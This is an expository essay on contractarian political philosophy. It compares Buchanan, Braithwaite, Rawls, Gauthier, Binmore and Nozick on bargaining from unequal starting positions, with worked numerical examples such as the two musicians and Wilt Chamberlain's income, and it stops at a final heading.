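In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock had relied on people's uncertainty about their own future, a condition often called the veil of uncertainty. In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. If any one member can order road repairs at public expense, everyone will order too many. The risk of paying for other people's decisions falls as more members have to agree, and disappears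 when all must. But bargaining takes more time and effort as the required number rises, especially near unanimity, when everybody can hold out for better terms. A rational person therefore wants the rule that minimizes the combined burden of the two. This rule may be well short of unanimity for ordinary public services, but it will be close to unanimity for changes to property rights, where a person could lose a great deal.

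This argument assumed that people already had property. Buchanan said so in 1975, explaining that the earlier book had not questioned how people came by their rights and that the new one would. Behind the veil of uncertainty, voters did not know how future votes would turn out, but they already had their holdings when they chose the rules.

Jackson and Stemplowska (2021) write in *A Quite Similar Enterprise … Interpreted Quite Differently* that Buchanan and Rawls seemed to be allies in the early 1960s. Both had learned from Knight. In 1968 the economist Milton Friedman nominated Rawls for the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of free-market thinkers, though Rawls never attended its conferences. Jackson and Stemplowska trace the later split to the two men's different responses to the politics of the 1970s and to their disagreement about how much theories of an ideal society matter.

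The split is already visible in *Rawls on Justice as Fairness*, Buchanan's 1972 review of *A Theory of Justice*. Buchanan imagines people choosing rules for a card game before they know what cards they will get. They would reject a rule under which the winner of the first round wins every later round. They could accept a rule that makes the rounds independent, or one that handicaps the winner for a few rounds. Buchanan concludes that this way of thinking can exclude some rules as unfair but cannot select a single best one. He agrees with Rawls that it excludes openly discriminatory limits on the right to vote. He also thinks the difference principle is fair, but sees no reason to treat it as the only fair rule of distribution.

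Buchanan illustrated this with two one-round games. In the first, the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. In the second, the winner gets 80 and the loser 20. He asked why the first game should be fair and the second unfair if both players have the same chance of winning.

Both games pay 50 on average, but a cautious player such as Niskanen's chooser, who values money by its square root, would value the first as much as a guaranteed 49.5 and the second as much as a guaranteed 45. This does not make the second game unfair, and two players who freely chose it would have no complaint about the result. But Rawls was asking which arrangement people would choose if offered both, and cautious people would choose the first. Buchanan had already argued that someone who believes in contracts should accept whatever people agree to behind the veil, without specifying it for them. Nobody can actually negotiate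 behind Rawls's veil, however, so we can only reason about what people would agree to there, as Rawls tried to do.

In the second half of the review, Buchanan also questioned the veil of ignorance. He thought it pointless to talk as if the ordinary people who make real political choices, with their ordinary interests, would reason themselves into an original position. "We start always from here", he wrote, and concluded that attainable consensus was the only meaningful principle for changing a constitution. He worried that judges would otherwise impose their own ideas of justice. Buchanan would rate the book highly if Rawls meant his principles as a contribution to a discussion aimed at consensus.

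In 1975, Buchanan assumed that the people on the island knew who they were and what they could take by force. This removed his 1972 reason for excluding unequal voting rights, since a weak enough man might agree to give up far more than his vote.

### The power to withdraw

In *A Hobbesian Interpretation of the Rawlsian Difference Principle* (1976), Buchanan tried to reach Rawls's conclusion from the island. He argued that people might choose the difference principle even if they weren't extremely afraid of risk, because no other rule would last. He defined the original position as Hobbesian anarchy, the war of each against all, and supposed that any person or small group could bring anarchy back by refusing to cooperate. A rule that maximized average welfare might leave some people so badly off that they would refuse to cooperate.

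Lehning explains in *Social Contract and Property Rights* (1978) that Buchanan keeps a veil of ignorance in this version. The people in anarchy do not yet know how productive they will be when they work together. They know only that each of them could wreck the arrangement by withdrawing. They treat equal shares as a halfway stage between anarchy and the final agreement, and they expect the worst off to withdraw from any unequal arrangement that does not make everyone better off than equal shares would. Lehning concludes that Rawls treats efficiency as a by-product of justice, and Buchanan does the reverse.

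This condition is looser than Rawls's principle. In the invented three-group economies from earlier sections, the worst-off group gets 10 under equality, 12 in economy B and 11 in economy C. On Lehning's account, nobody would expect the group to withdraw in C, because it has more than an equal share, although the difference principle favours B. The threat of withdrawal would rule out an economy that gave the groups 8, 40 and 90. To get from C to B, the worst-off group would have to threaten to give up its 11 to gain one more, and that threat is hard to believe if anarchy would leave it with much less.

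The argument also protects only people whose withdrawal would hurt others. Striking dockworkers can stop a country's trade, but a severely disabled person who stops cooperating may cause no disruption. Rawls held that a division according to threat advantage is unjust, and he would give such a person's representative the same vote behind the veil as anyone else's.

### Guesses about life without law

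Once a society has laws, nobody can see what people would hold without them. Buchanan admits this in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the next chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*. He imagines that A and B would hold 10 and 2 in anarchy and agree to a contract that gives them 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to think that each of them would now get 6 in anarchy, so A may accept a new contract that gives him 13 and B 9.

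Both men are still better off under the old contract than in anarchy. But if it broke down, B would lose only 1 while A would lose 9, so A has good reason to worry that B will break it. If the new contract broke down, B would lose 3 and A would lose 7. Buchanan thinks that in a large society the main danger to A is that the government will become less willing to protect his holdings.

People would have to guess how they would fare in anarchy, where many modern skills would be useless, Buchanan's example being those of an orchestra's lead violinist. He expected general strength and intelligence to be worth something in any conditions, whereas the value of an inherited fortune depends on laws that protect it. Heirs should therefore be especially willing to give up part of their wealth for security. Buchanan suggested that this partly explains why members of rich families so often call for justice,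 though they may not be aware of the motive.

Lehning's article shows how uncertain such guesses are. Buchanan often mentioned the student rebellions of the 1960s as an example of instability but did not take them as a sign that the distribution of power had shifted. Someone else could have read them that way and concluded it was time to renegotiate. This uncertainty is a small problem for Buchanan's theory as an explanation of why powerful people sometimes make concessions, because people act on their guesses whether or not they are correct. It is a bigger problem if the theory is supposed to say which terms are fair, because then the fair terms would depend on whose guess prevailed.

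### What an agreement on the island can justify

Buchanan did not claim to have kept all value judgments out of his account of how law could arise. *The Matrix of Contractarian Justice* (Buchanan and Lomasky 1984) defends agreement as a standard of what is good. Buchanan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky assume that political philosophy has to start from what individuals value, and that nobody's preferences count for more than anyone else's. They argue that if there are no outside standards or experts on value, the only satisfactory test of an arrangement is whether everybody accepts it.

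They also argue that Rawls's veil reduces autonomy. A person behind it accepts an outcome without knowing what it will mean for him, while someone who knows who he is and what he wants chooses a particular outcome for himself. This loss of autonomy is probably the best reason for wanting people to know their positions when they make an agreement. A woman who signs an employment contract knowing her skills and her other offers has chosen that job in a way that no party in the original position could.

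However, the value of a veto depends on what happens if someone uses it. If A refuses a deal in the invented case, he still has 8 bananas, while B has only 4. In the version that leads to slavery, B has about 1 if he refuses. Lehning notes that Buchanan wanted each person to count for one, and for as much as any other, but replies that if people acquire rights by force, some will count for much less than one.

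Buchanan's later views on consent raise another difficulty. In *Rules and Justice*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985), he and Brennan hold that people act justly when they keep to rules they have agreed to, so justice cannot be an independent standard for designing the rules. Unequal bargaining power does not cancel a promise. Nobody thinks a marriage is invalid because one partner was richer or had received more proposals. But a promise to a robber does not bind his victim, and a starving man who agrees to terrible risks for a crust of bread may not be fully bound either.

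By this standard the contract that resembles slavery would not bind B, since he signs it to stop A from taking nearly everything he grows. Even the milder contracts on the island are partly payments to stop raids. Buchanan could answer that these are more like truces, because both men can raid and both agree to stop. That gives A and B a good reason to keep the agreement. But two countries can sign a truce without agreeing that the border is in the right place, and B can keep his promise while thinking that A got too much.

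### Who can block a change

If only unanimous agreement can change people's rights, those who are well off under the present rules can keep those rules in place. Vanberg (2004), in *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, calls favouritism towards the status quo one of the most common and persistent objections to Buchanan's approach. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* reports two complaints from critics. The first is that replacing the existing rules takes everyone's support, so a few people can preserve them. The second is that people who happen to like those rules have more power than everybody else.

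Buchanan and Tullock had recognised part of this problem in 1962. They wrote that under unanimity voters would gain in proportion to "their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness", and that large groups would hardly ever agree. They accepted these drawbacks for property rights because they thought people would fear confiscation more than delay.

In 1975 Buchanan replied that starting from the status quo does not mean approving of it, and that almost everyone, himself included, would prefer some other arrangement. He gave the existing rules a special place only because they are the ones that exist, and any reform has to begin from them. He also asked who would have the right to impose a change without agreement, and where that right would come from. If a government can take half of someone's land whenever it likes, he argued, the person never really owned the land. He thought that people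 with more than they could hope to keep in a renegotiation would often have good reason to give some up, and that they would be inviting revolution if they refused and used the government to protect themselves.

The question of who would impose a change is serious, and it explains much of Buchanan's hostility to judges with theories of justice. But the existing rules are imposed too. Police will remove a landless family from an estate whether or not anyone in it ever agreed to the land law. Buchanan says we should evaluate such rules as if people had agreed to them, by asking whether they fall within what people could expect from a renegotiation. This gives the family some grounds for complaint, but only to the extent that its bargaining power would support them.

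Reformers can also pay for consent. In a Liberty Matters exchange on Buchanan's work (2013), the economist Peter Boettke wrote that a reformer who follows Buchanan must be ready to compensate those who would lose, even when the status quo favours them. Brennan and Buchanan discuss land reform as an example. Suppose that landowners receive 60 and tenants 40, and that dividing the estates would raise the total to 130, with 20 for the landowners and 110 for the tenants. If the tenants then paid the landowners 45, both groups would gain, with 65 each.

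Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that the tenants may refuse because they regard the landowners' holdings as unjust, or because they hope to win power and take the land for nothing. In that case the two sides disagree about the starting point. Brennan and Buchanan add that they could equally have used slavery in the American South in the 1850s as their example. By the same logic, reformers would have had to compensate the slaveholders for the loss of their slaves, and the slaves would have had no claim to compensation for what they had already lost.

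Brennan and Buchanan also suggest writing delays into new rules. A progressive income tax that begins in several years' time might win general support, because people cannot be sure what they will earn by then. By contrast, a tax on existing wealth falls on people who built it up under other rules and know exactly what they will lose. Poker players may agree to change the rules for future hands, but they would not agree to share out the chips after a game. Brennan and Buchanan think this uncertainty can partly replace Rawls's veil without asking people to ignore what they know. They accept that the uncertainty will never be complete, and that compensation will be needed to settle the remaining conflicts.

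In Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher*, Lomasky praises Buchanan for offering a way to improve rules from wherever a society happens to be, which he thinks Rawls's search for permanent principles does not provide. But he doubts that people would be uncertain enough about how new rules would affect them. For example, governments pass the cost of public pensions on to later generations. People know how old they are, so they can predict whether they would gain or lose from a new pension rule, even one designed to last.

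Inheritance causes the same difficulty for one of Buchanan's own proposals. He disliked inherited wealth and favoured almost confiscatory taxes on estates and gifts. Vanberg, replying to Brennan, pointed out that on Buchanan's theory such a tax can only be a proposal that everyone would have to accept, and he agreed with Brennan that it would probably fail. Delaying the tax by fifty years might win over people who are rich today, since they cannot know how their grandchildren will fare. But a family that had held its land for three centuries would have little doubt that its grandchildren would have to pay.

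## Two musicians sharing a wall: bargaining from unequal positions

Buchanan's islanders settle for whatever each can get the other to accept. Twenty years earlier, the Cambridge philosopher Braithwaite (1955) had tried to calculate what two people in unequal positions ought to accept. His *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* imagines that Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, and Luke, a classical pianist, are neighbours who disturb each other. *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), a review in the Spectator that swaps their instruments, explains that any sound louder than conversation carries between their flats and that both men have the same free hour each day.

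Each man would most like to play alone, and his second choice is to listen to the other play alone. Luke would rather have silence than both playing at once, but for Matthew silence is the worst outcome.

Braithwaite also measured how strongly the men felt, using the gambles they would accept. Luke, for example, is indifferent between listening to Matthew and tossing a coin to decide whether he plays alone or both play at once. Listening to Matthew is therefore halfway in value between his worst outcome and his best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the full set of values, with each man's worst outcome at 0 and his best at 1.

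These values cannot be used to compare Luke's best evening with Matthew's, so Braithwaite looked for a common unit. He considered two ways for each man to choose at random whether to play. The cautious way guarantees him the same average value whatever his neighbour does. The aggressive way keeps his neighbour's average as low as possible. Luke is cautious if he plays one evening in four and aggressive if he plays nine in ten. For Matthew, the figures are one in five and five in eight. Braithwaite assumed that Luke's gain from switching from cautious to aggressive while Matthew is cautious equals Matthew's gain from the same switch while Luke is cautious. Luke's whole scale then counts for five-sixths of Matthew's. The table gives the values in this unit, multiplied up to whole numbers.

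| What happens that evening | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 30 | 8 |
| Matthew plays alone | 15 | 36 |
| Neither plays | 5 | 0 |
| Both play at once | 0 | 4 |

If the men can't agree, both will play, because each does better relative to the other by playing, whatever the other does. Braithwaite took this noisy evening as the baseline and divided the evenings so that both men would gain the same amount over it. Luke gains 30 from an evening of playing alone and 15 from an evening of listening to Matthew. Matthew gains 32 from playing alone and 4 from listening to Luke. Over 43 evenings, if Luke plays on 17 and Matthew on 26, Luke gains 17 × 30 + 26 × 15 = 900, and Matthew gains 17 × 4 + 26 × 32 = 900.

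Matthew gets nine more evenings mainly because he minds the noise less than Luke does. Suppose he felt as Luke does about the two worst outcomes, so that both playing at once was worth 0 to him and silence was worth 4. With the rest of the table unchanged, equal gains would give Luke 21 evenings and Matthew 22.

Other rules favour Matthew too. Nash's rule, which picks the outcome with the largest product of gains, would give Luke only about three of the 43 evenings, partly because he enjoys listening to Matthew much more than Matthew enjoys listening to him. Choosing the highest total of the two men's values would give Matthew every evening, since the total is 51 when he plays and 38 when Luke does. That result reflects how much Matthew likes the trumpet and doesn't depend on what would happen if talks failed.

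All these answers depend on the figures. The Spectator objected that neither man could predict his own whims, which might upset Braithwaite's ruling the next day. The common unit is a more serious weakness, because Luke could reasonably ask why comparing cautious and aggressive ways of playing should decide how much his pleasure counts against Matthew's.

### Why Rawls rejects the timetable

Rawls discusses the musicians in a footnote to *A Theory of Justice*, beside his statement that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He requires principles of justice to rank people's conflicting claims. Trial by combat also ranks them, since one side wins, but people accept principles of justice to avoid settling matters by force and cunning. The ranking must therefore depend on relevant facts about people that are independent of their social position and their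 ability to intimidate others.

Matthew never threatens violence, and he may be a considerate neighbour. He gets more evenings because a breakdown in the talks would hurt Luke more. Rawls illustrates this by changing the instruments. If Matthew plays jazz on the drums and Luke plays violin sonatas, Matthew may not care whether Luke plays, so he can drum every evening without an agreement and has nothing to gain from one. Under Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for him to play as often as he liked.

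Rawls concludes that "clearly something has gone wrong". He thinks the analysis needs a morally acceptable starting point, and that nobody can find out what justice requires by taking people's circumstances and preferences as given and applying a theory of bargaining. He adds that the economist Amartya Sen had made a similar objection to Nash's rule. Binmore defends the rule but agrees on this point, and says in his 1988 paper that it has no merit as an ethical concept and only predicts what self-interested people would agree to under ideal conditions.

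Rawls does not suggest a timetable of his own, and his two principles apply to the main institutions of a society, not to neighbours. He objects to how Matthew gets the 26 evenings. That objection would not apply to a timetable that gave Matthew more evenings because he was preparing for a concert.

Rawls later applied the same objection more widely. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a passage from his *Restatement* saying that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls lists political power, wealth and native endowments alongside threat advantage. Someone could accept most of this list and still think that native endowments should count in the bargain.

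### Gauthier's corrected starting point

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier took that view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people with no moral commitments would still have reason to accept moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) contrasts this kind of contract, which goes back to Hobbes, with Rawls's, which assumes that the parties should treat one another as free and equal. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they can do, so he agrees with the distribution-first claim that people can bargain from known positions. However, he does not let them start from whatever they happen to hold.

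Gauthier corrects the starting point with a rule he calls the Lockean proviso, after Locke's condition that a person who takes land or goods from nature must leave enough for others. Gauthier's version forbids people to better their own position by making someone else's worse, except to avoid ending up worse off themselves. A person's position is made worse if they do less well than they would have if the other person had not been there. A thief breaks the rule because he gains at his victim's expense. A skilled fisherman who catches more than his neighbour does not break it if there are plenty of fish.

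Gauthier uses a story about masters and slaves to argue that self-interested people need this rule. The masters, who spend a great deal on guards and whips, offer to free the slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. The masters would save money, and the slaves would escape coercion. But once the guards have gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. The story fits Buchanan's slavery-like contract. Gauthier thinks people will willingly keep an agreement only if nobody's share depends on coercion that the agreement has ended.

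After correcting the starting point, people bargain over what they can produce together. Each first claims the most he could have while leaving the other no worse off than at the start, then gives up part of that claim. Gauthier measures a person's relative concession as the claim minus the final share, divided by the claim minus the starting point. A concession of 0 means someone gets everything he claimed, and 1 means he gains nothing from the agreement. The bargain should make the largest relative concession as small as possible, which in cases like these means both people make the same relative concession.

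This measure does not need Braithwaite's common unit, because doubling all of Luke's values would double both the top and bottom of his fraction and leave the result unchanged. If the starting point is both men playing at once, Luke would get four evenings in every eleven, or about 16 of the 43. Each man would give up about 32 percent of the gain he had claimed.

Gauthier's proviso may not help Luke, because it seems to leave Matthew's advantage intact. Matthew would play his trumpet every evening even if the flat next door were empty, so the noise is a side effect of something he does for its own sake. Unlike a thief, he does not better his position by worsening Luke's.

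### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two people can produce 100 units together. Without an agreement, Ann has 10 and Ben has 30. Ann can claim at most 70, because Ben must get at least 30, and Ben can claim at most 90. If Ann gets 40 and Ben 60, Ann's relative concession is (70 − 40) / (70 − 10), or one half, and Ben's is (90 − 60) / (90 − 30), also one half. Any other division would raise one person's relative concession above one half.

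Ben started and ended with 20 more than Ann. The bargaining did not favour him, because both followed the same rule and gave up the same proportion of what they claimed. Nash's rule and Braithwaite's rule of equal gains would also give Ann 40 and Ben 60 if each unit is worth the same to both, so the disagreements between bargaining theorists make no difference here.

Suppose that 10 of Ben's 30 units came from robbing Ann. Gauthier's proviso requires them to start from 20 each. Each can then claim 80, and they end up with 50 each, again conceding half. If they had ignored the robbery, Ben would have ended up with 60 and kept the full benefit of what he stole.

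Ben could even gain by destroying Ann's goods. If he burned 10 of her 20 units instead of stealing them, they would start from 10 and 20, and the rule would give Ann 45 and Ben 55. Ben would get 5 more than if he had left her goods alone. Without a rule about the starting point, people who expect to bargain have a reason to harm each other beforehand.

The example proves that a fair bargaining procedure carries differences in the starting positions into the result, whether those differences are fair or unfair. It does not prove that 40 and 60 is unfair. If Ben had 30 because he worked three times as long as Ann, the final gap of 20 might be quite reasonable, but to defend the result he would have to defend his 30.

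The proviso can also leave a poor person worse off than Buchanan's method does. In the earlier case where A grows 20 bananas on good land and B grows only 4, Buchanan's method can leave B with 9, because A gives him bananas to stop raiding. Under the proviso, B may not count on raids, so he starts from 4 and A from 20. Together they already have all 24 bananas, so there is nothing left to share. The proviso would correct this if A had driven B off the good land, but it gives B no claim merely because A happened to live on better soil.

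Gauthier therefore holds a limited version of the corrective claim. He would undo theft and coercion but would not compensate people for bad luck.

### Why Gauthier lets talents count

Gauthier treats each person's body and abilities as a basic endowment that the person brings to the bargain. A person can use these without taking them from anyone, and nobody else could have used them if that person had not existed. Suppose Ben has 30 and Ann has 10 because he is stronger. If he vanished, she would still have 10, so his strength does not make her worse off. In Gauthier's view, she has no complaint about his 30, and requiring him to begin from an equal share would make him responsible for making up what she lacks.

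Rawls would answer that Ben did nothing to deserve his strength. Gauthier can accept this, because the proviso requires only that people did not get what they have at someone else's expense, not that they deserve it. Their basic disagreement is whether Ann and Ben need to justify their starting points to each other at all. Gauthier's view is natural if Ann and Ben are strangers who may or may not trade. It is less natural if they are citizens who grew up under the same laws and schools, since nobody can say what Ben's talent would have been worth without those laws and schools.

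Gauthier took some account of this. He discussed the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, whose skills were so rare that he could earn far more than he needed to be willing to play. Economists call the extra money rent. Gauthier thought that Gretzky had a right to use his skills as he liked but no right to the rent, which exists only because other people take part in the game and pay to watch. He treated the rent as part of what people produce together, so society could tax it and share it out. On this point he is closer to Rawls than his starting points of 10 and 30 suggest.

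Gauthier is much further from Rawls on people who can produce little or nothing. If Ben can make 30 alone and no more with Ann's help, there is no gain to divide, and she keeps whatever she had. He accepted that people with very severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Many readers would doubt for this reason that such a morality can be the whole of justice.

### Binmore's criticism

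Binmore shares Gauthier's aim of explaining morality as an agreement between self-interested people, but he thinks Gauthier's account of bargaining fails. Gauthier argued that nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession that he would not be willing to make himself. Binmore finds it attractive to say that a rational person expects others to act as he would in identical circumstances, but Gauthier needs this to hold in circumstances that are merely equivalent. Gauthier treats Ann giving up half of her possible gain as equivalent to Ben giving up half of his, and Binmore says Gauthier does not defend this way of measuring concessions.

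Binmore also sees no purpose in the claims, since Ann and Ben already know that she could get at most 70 and he at most 90. He doubts that any rule could be right for all bargaining, because the result depends on what the bargainers can actually do. Game theorists have designed a procedure that leads to the same result as Gauthier's. The two people bid against each other by naming probabilities, the winner proposes a division, and a referee holds a lottery to decide whether it takes effect. Binmore asks who set up this game and where the referee came from.

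In a more natural procedure, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, the two people take turns making offers until one accepts. Both lose something with each delay, and the more patient person gets more. As the delays become very short, the outcome approaches Nash's division, weighted by patience.

Binmore changes what counts as the starting point by distinguishing what people have while they argue from what they would have if they gave up and left. Suppose Ann and Ben could earn 10 and 30 in other jobs, but neither earns anything during the negotiation. If they are equally patient, they will get 50 each. Ben can't improve his share by threatening to leave for 30 when staying will bring him 50. His other job would matter only if it paid more than 50. If it paid 60, he would get 60. But if 10 and 30 are what they live on during the talks, for instance because Ben has savings,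 the result is 40 and 60 again. For self-interested bargainers, an initial inequality therefore matters most when it lets one side hold out longer or more comfortably. Matthew has this advantage because he suffers less on every noisy evening before the men agree.

Binmore is also uncomfortable with the proviso. He understands why Gauthier wants his criteria for the starting point, but he finds the arguments for them ad hoc, and he doesn't think anyone can choose a starting point as if it were part of the agreement. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to persuade people who have no moral commitments. If Ben can rob Ann with impunity, he needs a self-interested reason to bargain as though he hadn't. Gauthier's reason is that Ann will not willingly keep an agreement based on the robbery, but this is enough only if Ben needs her willing cooperation. The proviso needs much less support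 for someone who already thinks robbery is wrong.

Gauthier had dismissed threats as idle because rational people never carry them out. Binmore replies that people's agreements still depend on what would happen if they failed to agree. Braithwaite's timetable gives Matthew 26 evenings because of the prospect of him and Luke playing at the same time, even though they never do so under the timetable.

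Vanderschraaf (2018), in *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, objects to this way of reasoning because it requires people to know too much. He treats solutions to bargaining problems as conventions that people can learn from experience or adopt because one division stands out. Two neighbours might alternate evenings because that is the first arrangement anyone would think of. Such a convention could remove Matthew's advantage, but it could also preserve an old inequality that everybody had got used to.

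### What Gauthier changed later

Gauthier later described his rule in terms of gains instead of concessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the maximin proportionate gain solution and says he was still defending it in 2013. The rule is to make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A person's proportionate gain is his gain divided by the most he could have gained. Ann and Ben each gain 30 out of a possible 60, so the answer is still 40 and 60.

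He made larger changes to his account of why people would keep their agreements. In 1986 he argued that a rational person would become a constrained maximizer, someone who cooperates with others as long as he expects them to cooperate too. Two such people will cooperate in the Prisoners' Dilemma, but others will cheat anyone known to cheat whenever it benefits him. Becoming a constrained maximizer can therefore only benefit a person, provided that others can tell what kind of person he is. Critics doubt that people can tell this reliably enough.

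The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* reports that Gauthier moved from writing about dispositions to writing about plans, intentions and ways of deliberating, and eventually gave up the idea that being rational means maximizing one's own utility. The change matters for Ann and Ben if either could take the other's share once the work is done. It matters less for the musicians, because on Luke's evenings Matthew gets 8 by listening and only 4 by joining in, so he has no reason to break the timetable once he is sure that Luke will play.

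## Wilt Chamberlain's income: Nozick's denial that holdings are dealt out

Rawls, Buchanan, Braithwaite and Gauthier all describe people who have something to divide, whether it is income, bananas or free evenings. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) denied that a society has any such stock to share out. Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, spent much of the book's longest chapter on *A Theory of Justice*. He argued that people make things, or get them from others who made them, so the things already belong to someone when questions of fairness come up. If he is right, no one ever made an initial distribution, and it makes little sense to ask whether a society should set its rules before or after one.

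### How people come to own things

Nozick calls whatever a person possesses a holding, and he calls his account of just holdings the entitlement theory. A principle of acquisition governs how someone may come to own an unowned thing. A principle of transfer governs how things may pass from one owner to another, allowing sales and gifts but not theft or fraud. If everybody got what they have in these ways, the distribution is just, however unequal it is. If somebody broke the rules, a principle of rectification requires moving holdings towards what people would have held without the injustice. Nozick admits that he only sketches the three principles.

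Nozick suggests that where records are poor, a rough rule for rectifying past injustice might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, because the poorest are the most likely to be descended from victims. He adds that this example may be implausible. Still, a country with a bad enough history could end up with something like the difference principle for reasons unrelated to the original position.

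Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in logic, since just steps from a just distribution lead to another just distribution, as valid steps from true premises lead to a true conclusion. The comparison fails in one respect. A conclusion is true if someone *could* have deduced it from true premises, but a thief is not entitled to his loot just because his victims could have given it to him. Rawls likewise holds that the result of a fair gamble is just only if the gamblers actually make the bets, so the two agree that history matters.

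Under what Nozick calls an end-state principle, only the shape of the distribution matters. If one person has ten and another has five, making them swap would make no difference. A patterned principle matches people's shares to some feature such as need, effort or merit. Nozick's theory is neither kind, because in a free society some people live on wages, some on gifts or inheritances, and some on gambling winnings. He sums it up as "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen."

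Acquisition is the least developed part of the theory. Locke thought that people come to own land by working on it and so mixing their labour with it. Nozick doubts the reasoning, since a man who pours his tomato juice into the sea has mixed something he owns with something he does not, and loses the juice without gaining the sea. But Nozick keeps Locke's condition that nobody may take permanent ownership of a thing if this leaves the people who can no longer use it worse off. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may therefore not charge whatever he likes, even if the other holes dried up through no fault of his. A researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because he has taken nothing that others had.

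Applying this condition requires a baseline for judging whether people are worse off. Nozick says that the question needs more work than he can give it, but he uses a very low baseline, roughly how people would live if nobody could own land and materials privately. He therefore thinks markets will hardly ever violate the condition. A landless labourer in a rich country is probably better off than he would be without private property. Many other systems of property might also leave him better off than that baseline, and some of them would give him more than he has now.

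### What a million ticket buyers prove

Nozick's most famous example lets the reader choose any starting distribution, D1, which might give everybody an equal share. Wilt Chamberlain, a great basketball player of the time, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. The fans happily drop the money into a box with his name on it. In one season a million people come, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anybody else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2 and asks whether it is unjust.

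Nozick argues that D2, the distribution after fans have paid to watch Chamberlain, cannot be unjust. The reader has already agreed that the initial distribution, D1, was just, so the fans were entitled to their money, and they chose to spend it on watching him when they could have bought sweets or magazines. People who never went to a game still have exactly what they had under D1. They had no claim on the fans' quarters before the game, so it is hard to see how they could have gained one when the fans gave them to Chamberlain.

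The same thing could happen under socialism. Nozick imagines melting down some of his possessions to build a machine and offering people a weekly philosophy lecture in exchange for turning its handle. Private industry would soon develop unless the government banned what he calls "capitalist acts between consenting adults".

Nozick uses the Chamberlain example to argue that no end-state or patterned principle can stay satisfied without "continuous interference with people's lives", because a government will have to stop people from giving their money away or keep taking it back from those who receive it. He allows that some very weak patterns might survive free exchange, and says it would be better to prove a theorem about this.

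Nozick is surely right that equal shares will not stay equal if people may spend them, but that alone does not show that taxing Chamberlain is unjust. Suppose the law under D1 included a 50 percent tax on income above $100,000. Chamberlain would pay $75,000 and keep $175,000. The fans would know this when they bought their tickets, and nobody would stop the games. To object to the tax, Nozick needs the further premise that the shares under D1 came with a full right to give money to someone who may then keep all of it. He thinks this premise is obvious, and asks what the money was for if people could not do something with it. But the fans can do a great deal with their money even if income is taxed, and a reader can choose D1 without accepting Nozick's idea of ownership.

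The example also has less force against Rawls than against someone who wants equal shares. The difference principle does not set a correct income for a basketball player. It would let Chamberlain keep $175,000, or the full $250,000, if a system that taxed him at that rate did the most for the worst off. Rawls replied in the *Restatement* that such taxes are not unpredictable interference, since everybody knows about them in advance.

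The claim that outsiders still have what they had is also open to doubt. Nozick concedes in a footnote that a transfer between two people can change a third person's options. If a few very rich people move to a seaside town, a cleaner there keeps every dollar she had but can no longer afford the rent. If they pay for political campaigns, her vote may count for less. Rawls wanted to guarantee the fair value of the political liberties to prevent this kind of harm.

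### Manna and examination marks

Rawls said justice concerns how to divide the benefits of social cooperation. Nozick asks why cooperation should raise this problem at all. He imagines ten Robinson Crusoes who discover each other by radio after living for two years on separate islands. He thinks the one with the poorest island would clearly have no claim of justice on the others, even if they could send goods between the islands. If they start trading, each knows what he made and what he accepted for it, so it is unclear why trade should create a new claim.

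Nozick argues that Rawls cannot claim it is impossible to tell who made what when people work together, because the difference principle allows higher pay as an incentive. To offer a bonus that benefits everybody, an employer has to know roughly who will produce more because of it.

Even if cooperation does create something to share, Rawls may be dividing the wrong amount. Ann and Ben, the bargainers in the previous section, could make 10 and 30 working alone, and 100 working together. Nozick thinks people who were really deciding whether to cooperate would ask how to divide the extra 60, whereas Rawls's parties decide how to divide the whole 100.

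Nozick says that the difference principle would make sense for manna from heaven. If food fell from the sky, nobody had a special claim to it, and the amount depended on how people agreed to divide it, they might well choose the rule that made the smallest share as large as possible. But things that people produce "come into the world already attached to people", and he thinks Rawls's veil of ignorance hides these attachments.

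Nozick imagines a class of students who have studied for a year and sat their examinations but have not seen their marks. Someone tells them to divide up the marks themselves, keeping the total fixed. Suppose the real marks are 90, 70 and 50. The students will probably agree on 70 each. If the total could vary with the division, they might agree to make the lowest mark as high as possible. Nozick argues that they have no self-interested reason to choose the rule that each student gets the mark he or she earned. The opposite rule would give 90 to the student who earned 50, and 50 to the student who earned 90. Under both rules the marks are 90, 70 and 50, and a student who knows nothing about her own work is equally likely to get any of them.

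Nozick concludes that people behind a veil of ignorance can only compare end results. They may pick a rule that rewards work, but only because of what it leads to, not because the worker has earned the reward. If anyone is entitled to anything because of how they got it, people in the original position will miss that fact or give the wrong reason for it.

This is Nozick's best argument against Rawls, although his example of students choosing how to distribute marks exaggerates it, because they choose after the work is over. Students choosing at the start of the year would know that they still had to decide how hard to study, and few would want a rule that gave the best mark to the worst paper. Nozick mentions this difference in passing. Rawls's parties are like the students at the start of the year, since they choose rules for whole lives of work. But those students' reason for marking by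 merit would still be that it gives better results. The original position has no place for the thought that a student with 90 has a claim to it *because she earned it*. Rawls would say that she has earned it only under the rules of marking, so her having earned it cannot help anyone choose those rules. Nozick needs some claims to property that exist before any public rules, but he does not derive them. He writes in his preface that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of individual rights.

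### The offer from the better endowed

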